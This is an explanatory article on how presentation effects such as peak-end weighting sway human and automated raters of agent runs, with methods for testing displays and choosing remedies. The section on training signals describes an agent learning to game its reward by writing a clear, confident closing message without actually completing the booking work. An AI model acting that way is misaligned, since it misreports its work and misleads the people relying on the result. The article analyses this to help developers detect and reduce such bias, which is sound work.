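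The ambiguity can extend beyond A and B. When Ghosal and colleagues simulated an extremely short-sighted person, all the reward functions they sampled explained the person's behaviour about equally well.

Other evidence can rule out some explanations. For example, comparing runs that finish in the same state removes most of the difference in what raters expect to happen next.

A developer can also tell raters what to value. If raters know that only the total counts and still pick run B, their own values can't explain the choice. Ghosal and colleagues gave seven people reward functions for a small grid world, then asked them to compare routes and to demonstrate good ones. They compared routes almost perfectly, so there was little bias to find, but this result is reassuring only for tasks where the whole run fits on one screen.

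Live reactions provide evidence that doesn't depend on a final verdict. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used 876 corrections that 120 people made while watching a robot. They tested whether, before someone steps in, the robot's behaviour seems to get steadily worse or seems to improve to a peak and then get worse. The peak-end rule inspired the idea of a peak, though that rule is about how people judge an experience afterwards.

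Comparing moments before a correction worked well for predicting when people would intervene. Comparing the corrected movement with the original plan was particularly useful for inferring the person's goal. For the booking agent, recording when raters wanted to stop the run could show that they disliked B's early steps, even if they later chose B.

### How training rewards a good finish

In many training methods, the score for a run affects every action in it. *SeekJudge* (2026) describes one for agents that operate computers. The agent attempts the same goal eight times, and all the steps of an attempt share one training signal:

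signal = (reward of this attempt − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes an attempt's actions more likely if its signal is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the group contained only runs A and B, rewards based on peak and end would give A a signal of −1 and B a signal of +1. Training would then encourage all five of B's steps, including the one worth 2, and discourage A's four sound steps. Rewards based on the true totals would reverse these signals.

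The *SeekJudge* reward includes an average of the step scores, so that an agent can't earn more simply by taking more steps. But averaging can also penalise useful work. A sixth step of quality 4 would raise A's total from 27 to 31 but lower its average from 5.4 to 5.2.

Over many updates, the agent can learn to shift its effort to the steps where raters notice it. If it produced (6, 2, 2, 2, 9) instead of run A, the total would fall from 27 to 21, but the peak-end score would double from 4.5 to 9. The easiest way to get a 9 at the end may be to write a clear, confident closing message without changing anything in the booking system.

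A developer can weaken this incentive by having raters judge the work before they see the closing message, then score the message separately. The message's score can then make up a small, fixed share of the reward.

An agent may favour peaks even if its raters did not. In *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias*, Veselý, Todorov and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network, without human feedback, to estimate the value of two ten-step paths. One path paid 2 at every step, for a discounted total of 16.05. The other paid 10 at step 3, 6 at the end and nothing in between, for a discounted total of 12.81. At some settings of the learning algorithm, the network gave the second path a higher value. The error disappeared with an optimiser that scales down unusually large updates. A developer should check whether the reward model itself scores peaks too highly before attributing the bias to raters.

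### Directing an agent's effort to peaks and endings

Some developers want agents to pay special attention to peaks and endings. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Alignment in Time*, introduce APEMO, a program that leaves the language model unchanged but decides where in a run to spend extra computing effort. It looks for signs of trouble, such as repetition or drifting off the subject, and directs repairs to the worst moments and the ending. Its aim is to maximise the expected value of

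αQ + βR − γF − λC

where Q is the quality of the run, R an estimate of how likely a user would be to use the system again, F an estimate of frustration, and C the cost. The Greek letters set how much each part counts. Quality depends on the best turn and the last two:

Q = wₚ × max(q₁, …, q_T) + wₑ × mean(q_T₋₁, q_T)

With both weights at ½, run A scores 5.25 and run B 6.75, so this formula also ranks the messier run higher. Q leaves out most of the bad moments that APEMO is supposed to repair. If A's third step fell from 6 to 0, its Q would still be 5.25, and only the frustration term could reflect the failure.

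Shi and DiFranzo tested APEMO mainly on language models with one to two billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. In 20 runs of eight turns each, APEMO scored 14.5% higher on quality than a simpler scheduler that also used peaks and endings, at a 6.3% higher cost. The estimated chance of reuse rose by 0.06. When they deliberately damaged the reasoning partway through, APEMO's endings scored 30% higher on quality than the simpler scheduler's, but the evidence that it recovered better in the turns just after the damage was mixed.

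No people judged any of these runs, as Shi and DiFranzo acknowledge. The scores for quality, frustration and chance of reuse were all computed, so the experiments show that APEMO can improve its own measures, not that users would be more satisfied or that the work was better. Extra effort at the end is easy to justify if it goes into rerunning a failed test, but a reward model trained on overall verdicts may not distinguish that from rewriting the final message.

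## Testing a feedback procedure for presentation effects

A fairly small experiment can reveal whether a display has swayed the raters, but collecting more labels of the same kind can't. The collector shows people the same pairs of runs in two ways and measures the flip rate, the share of comparisons whose winner changes. People also change their minds when the display stays the same, so the flip rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often that happens.

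### Labels as survey answers

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, compare collecting preference labels with survey research, since both elicit, filter and combine people's judgements. They find current practice weak by survey standards in whether the questions measure the intended quality, which population the raters represent, and how developers combine and interpret the answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite this view and conclude that feedback reflects both what people want and the interface that collects it. Because each label answers a particular question on a particular screen, collectors should test the question before relying on the labels.

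Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran such checks on two existing sets of ratings. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot replies, they found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of these (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same exchange of greetings three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points when two requests had the same meaning but different wording, though that figure comes from only three pairs of requests.

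A label can still be useful even if the same person would sometimes answer differently. Someone who would pick run A on 75% of occasions has a weak but real preference for it, yet two of their answers will differ 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25). Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such labels can be reasonable. They object to treating all variation as a sign of weak preference, because some people have no preference and some answers depend on the wording or the order, and a model shouldn't learn those effects.

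Consistent answers don't prove that a label is good. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will consistently answer a different question from the one the developer meant to ask. To discover this, whoever collects the feedback has to ask raters how they understood the question.

### Running the test

A team can test one feature of its procedure as follows:

1. Choose the feature, such as a list or a chart, and write down which kind of run it is likely to favour.
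2. Draw pairs of runs at random from those that raters normally judge, and keep these runs fixed throughout.
3. Collect verdicts on every pair under both versions, with the same question, time limit and supporting evidence.
4. Randomise everything else that could matter, including which version comes first, which run appears on the left and the order of the pairs.
5. Show one version twice, with the same delay between viewings, to measure how often verdicts change by themselves.
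6. Decide before looking at the results how large an effect would matter.

The pairs have to include close calls, because judgements of these flip most easily. A team that tests only easy pairs could wrongly conclude that its display is harmless. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested automated judges, including typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. In most of their tests, irrelevant changes flipped 30% of the verdicts these models had given with less than 60% confidence, but only 3% of those given with more than 90%.

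Some features, such as a screenshot or a cheerful closing message, appear in only one run of a pair. The team should add them to the better run in half the pairs and to the worse run in the other half. When Lukassen and colleagues added an invented citation to the worse of two answers, the accuracy of the typical typed decision model rose from 66% to 81%, but it fell to 41% when they added the citation to the better answer. The models marked down whichever answer had the citation, and a test with citations only on worse answers would have made that bias look like good judgement.

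### A worked example

In this invented example, raters judge 200 pairs of runs, each with a shorter run and a longer one. They judge every pair twice, once from a list of the minutes lost at each stage and once from a bar chart with a shared frame. The team expects raters to choose the shorter run more often with the chart, because it makes length easier to see.

| Verdict with the list | Chart: shorter run wins | Chart: longer run wins |
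|---|---|---|
| Shorter run wins | 90 | 10 |
| Longer run wins | 30 | 70 |

Forty verdicts flip, a rate of 20%. Of these, 30 move towards the shorter run and 10 move away from it, so the shorter run wins 100 comparisons with the list and 120 with the chart. McNemar's test checks whether flips in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than chance would explain:

statistic = (30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10

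If the display made no difference, a value this large would occur in about two tests in a thousand (p ≈ 0.002). The formula doesn't include the 160 pairs that didn't flip.

If 12% of verdicts flip when raters see the list twice, about 8 of the 20 percentage points exceed ordinary noise. Lukassen and colleagues call this difference the excess. It can slightly understate a display's effect, because a random change sometimes cancels one that the display caused.

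McNemar's test and the excess can give different results. If the chart had moved 20 verdicts each way, McNemar's statistic would be zero, but the excess would still be 8 points. The chart would then be changing individual verdicts without favouring shorter runs overall.

The repeat test needs to be large too. If the 12% came from another 200 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the excess would run from about 1 to 15 points. With only 50 pairs, it would run from about −3 to 19, which includes zero. Lukassen and colleagues call an excess a bias only when the whole interval lies above 5 points. With 200 pairs, the team would therefore have good evidence that the chart favours shorter runs, but not that the excess is large enough to matter by that rule.

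When the same pairs supply both flip rates, a permutation test is more suitable. Each pair then has three verdicts, two from the list and one from the chart. If the chart has no effect, the second list verdict and the chart verdict are interchangeable. A program swaps these two at random within each pair, recalculates the excess, and repeats this thousands of times to estimate how often chance produces an excess as large as the observed one.

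All the figures above treat the 200 pairs as independent evidence, which they aren't if ten people judged 20 pairs each. A common correction divides the number of judgements by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of judgements per rater and ρ measures how alike one rater's results are. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.05, the divisor is 1.95, so the 200 pairs are worth about 103 independent ones. McNemar's statistic falls to roughly 5, and p rises to about 0.02. In a study of automated judges, Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, used the same correction for repeated test items and found that 8,387 results were worth only about 870 independent ones.

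### Using the same raters or different ones

Having the same people judge both versions is more efficient than using separate groups, because a rater's personal tastes affect both verdicts equally. In the example, the 95% interval for the shorter run's 10-point gain is about 4 to 16 points. If two separate groups had produced the same totals, the interval would be about 0 to 20 points. Separate groups would need about two and a half times as many judgements to reach the same precision.

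The drawback is that raters may remember their first verdict and stick to it, which hides flips. A gap of several days helps, as does putting other pairs in between. Half the raters should start with the list and half with the chart.

Different raters are necessary when one version reveals information that the other leaves out. For example, raters who have read a full log know what its summary omits, and raters who have compared two trajectories side by side have already seen an alternative when they rate one alone. Separate groups are also safer for testing the wording of a question, since raters who see both wordings may guess the purpose of the test.

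When a different group sees each version, a changed verdict on a pair means that two people disagreed. The noise figure must therefore measure how often two people disagree when they see the same version. If the team instead measures how often one person's repeated answers differ, it will mistake ordinary disagreement between people for an effect of the display.

### Finding out what raters weigh

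A flip rate shows that a display matters but not why. The chart might make raters add up the stages, or it might draw their attention to the tallest bar. To distinguish these, the team needs moment ratings for each step, preferably from people who haven't given a verdict. It can then fit a logistic regression:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = b₁Δsum + b₂Δaverage + b₃Δpeak + b₄Δend

Here P is the chance that a rater picks run A, each Δ is A's figure minus B's, and each b is the weight raters seem to give that figure. To test the effect of the display, the team adds a term c × D × Δend, where D is 1 for the chart and 0 for the list. A positive c means raters give endings more weight when they see the chart. Similar terms can test whether the display changes the weights of the other three figures.

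As in the colonoscopy research, these figures tend to rise and fall together. If the other three figures explain 90% of the variation in Δaverage, the uncertainty in its weight is about √(1/(1 − 0.9)) = 3.2 times what it would be if the figures were unrelated. If every run has the same number of steps, the sum is a multiple of the average, and no regression can separate their effects.

It is better to look for pairs that differ in one figure at a time.

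| Figure that differs | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| End (6 or 3) | {5, 8, 3, 6} | {5, 8, 6, 3} |
| Peak (7 or 9) | {3, 7, 7, 3, 5} | {3, 9, 5, 3, 5} |
| Sum (18 or 36) | {4, 8, 6} | {4, 8, 6, 4, 8, 6} |
| Average (6 or 4.5) | {6, 6, 6} | {3, 6, 3, 6} |

Real runs seldom match this neatly, but a program can search a large archive for pairs that come close. The team should then check whether adding the peak and end to the average improves predictions for pairs it left out of the fit.

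Noisy step ratings can distort this comparison. Errors largely cancel in an average of fifty ratings but not in a single rating of the last step, so the average may predict verdicts better even when raters rely on the ending. Having several people rate the peak and the last step reduces the problem. Fitting the weights separately for each rater, as Liersch and McKenzie did, shows whether the group's weights match those of any individual rater.

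### Choosing a remedy

Randomising is the easiest remedy and suits features with no correct setting, such as which run appears on the left, but it does not correct individual labels.

Averaging over both versions can remove the effect from each comparison. Lukassen and colleagues asked typed decision models for a verdict in both orders and averaged the two probabilities, which eliminates position bias because each answer appears once in each position. This doubled the number of model calls and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points.

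Averaging results across displays does not necessarily cancel their errors. In the worked example, the shorter run wins 50% of comparisons when the runs are shown as a list and 60% when they are shown as a chart, for an average of 55%. This average is correct only if the two displays err by equal amounts in opposite directions. If the list gives the correct rate, the average still contains half of the chart's error.

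Training raters can bring their verdicts closer to a chosen formula, though the improvement doesn't always carry over to a new task. Telling a judge to ignore a feature may have very little effect. Lukassen and colleagues instructed every automated judge to ignore the order of the answers, but all eight typed decision models still showed a position bias.

Removing inconsistent raters can change the overall judgements. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored requests 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Part of this difference may be arithmetic, because someone who scores nearly everything 100 has little room to be inconsistent. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed in 18.6% of cases. They did not establish whether such filtering leads to better reward models.

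An objective outcome can sometimes show which display is right, which none of these remedies can do. Suppose that, for the 40 pairs that flipped, the team runs a month of old reservations through each repaired system. The list's verdict is correct in 26 pairs and the chart's in 14. The other 160 pairs got the same verdict from both displays, so checking them wouldn't change the comparison. Over all 200 pairs, the list is right 6 percentage points more often. McNemar's statistic is 3.6 (p ≈ 0.06), so the team should test more pairs before it abandons the chart.

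An outcome check is the strongest of these remedies, but only for judging results. To judge decisions or recoveries, the team has to decide by reasoning which display to use, and then use it for every run.

### The same test for automated judges

Many developers use language models as judges in place of people. These models are easier to test than people because each request can start a new conversation with no memory of the last. The test still needs to repeat identical prompts, because a model's verdict can change even when the prompt doesn't. On one set of questions, two of the 2026 models that Lukassen and colleagues tested, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B, changed about 9% of their verdicts when given the same prompt again. Typed decision models rarely did so. The typical typed decision model looked more robust than the typical 2026 language model in eight of eleven tests when judged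 by raw flip rates, but it was more robust in only three after subtracting this noise.

Judging many items in one conversation can itself shift a model's answers. Temkit asked twelve models yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals. Each question came either alone or after 5 to 50 others with mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers. The earlier answers shifted the chance of a "no" by about five percentage points on average, and the effect was about twice as strong on questions where the model was unsure. Five earlier answers had as much effect as fifty, and their position in the conversation made no difference.

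Temkit describes this as a pull towards the earlier answers, but by the paper's definition of its bias score, the negative average it reports would mean a push away from them. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because Temkit's program could not classify about 7% of the replies. Depending on how those replies are counted, the effect could be close to zero or nearly twice as large as reported. Starting a new conversation for every item avoids the problem in either case.

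Position bias, the best-known fault of automated judges, has become much smaller in language models. Swapping the order of two answers changed 37 in 100 verdicts beyond noise for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but at most 6 for the five models from 2026. For typed decision models, it changed as many as 24. GPT-3.5 Turbo also rewarded padding, while all five newer models marked down a good answer when it was padded.

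Tone still affects both kinds of judge. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut the accuracy of the typical typed decision model from 99% to 42%, although the rewriting may also have made the answers less clear.

Letting a model reason before it judges may reduce presentation effects. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested a small model, Qwen 3 4B. Reasoning raised its consistency from 83% to 91% when they swapped the order of the answers, and from 74% to 83% when they padded the worse answer. They didn't subtract ordinary noise from these figures, so part of the gain may come from fewer random changes in the model's judgements.

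Those tests used short answers, but agents' runs are much longer. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of runs by agents that use tools. The best judge, Qwen-Plus, averaged 70% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than guessing. The drop was steepest for language models that read both runs at once and gentler for reward models that score each run separately.

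The longest run in the set had fewer than 30,000 tokens, and most were far shorter, so the results for the longest inputs are probably based on few pairs. The judges included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and newer models may perform better. But raw logs from coding agents can be far longer than these runs, so a team should test at what length its own judge begins to fail.

### Human biases and new ones

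Automated judges share some human weaknesses, such as sensitivity to order, but they also make errors that research on people wouldn't predict. In Plan-RewardBench, they often overlooked a safety violation at the end of a run if the earlier turns had been harmless. The peak-end rule would predict the opposite, since the violation was both the worst moment and the last. The judges also rewarded unnecessary tool calls and gave agents credit for retrying a failed command without changing anything.

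*MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared people with three older models (GPT-4o Realtime, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Omni-Turbo) as judges of spoken conversations. The models agreed with people when one response was clearly better or the criteria were explicit, but they showed position and length biases. Among eleven sets of responses, ten from AI systems and one from human speakers, people ranked the human set fifth, while the models ranked it tenth, ninth and last.

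The research on people varies peaks, endings and length separately, but none of these benchmarks does. A team can do this by giving its judge the same matched pairs, in the same two displays, as its raters. If the judge and the raters switch to the shorter run on the same pairs, they share the bias, and replacing the raters with the judge won't remove it. If the judge switches on other pairs, it has a different bias.

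A second model may not be an independent check either. Lukassen and colleagues found that typed decision models and the 2026 language models tended to flip on the same prompts, with a correlation of .95.
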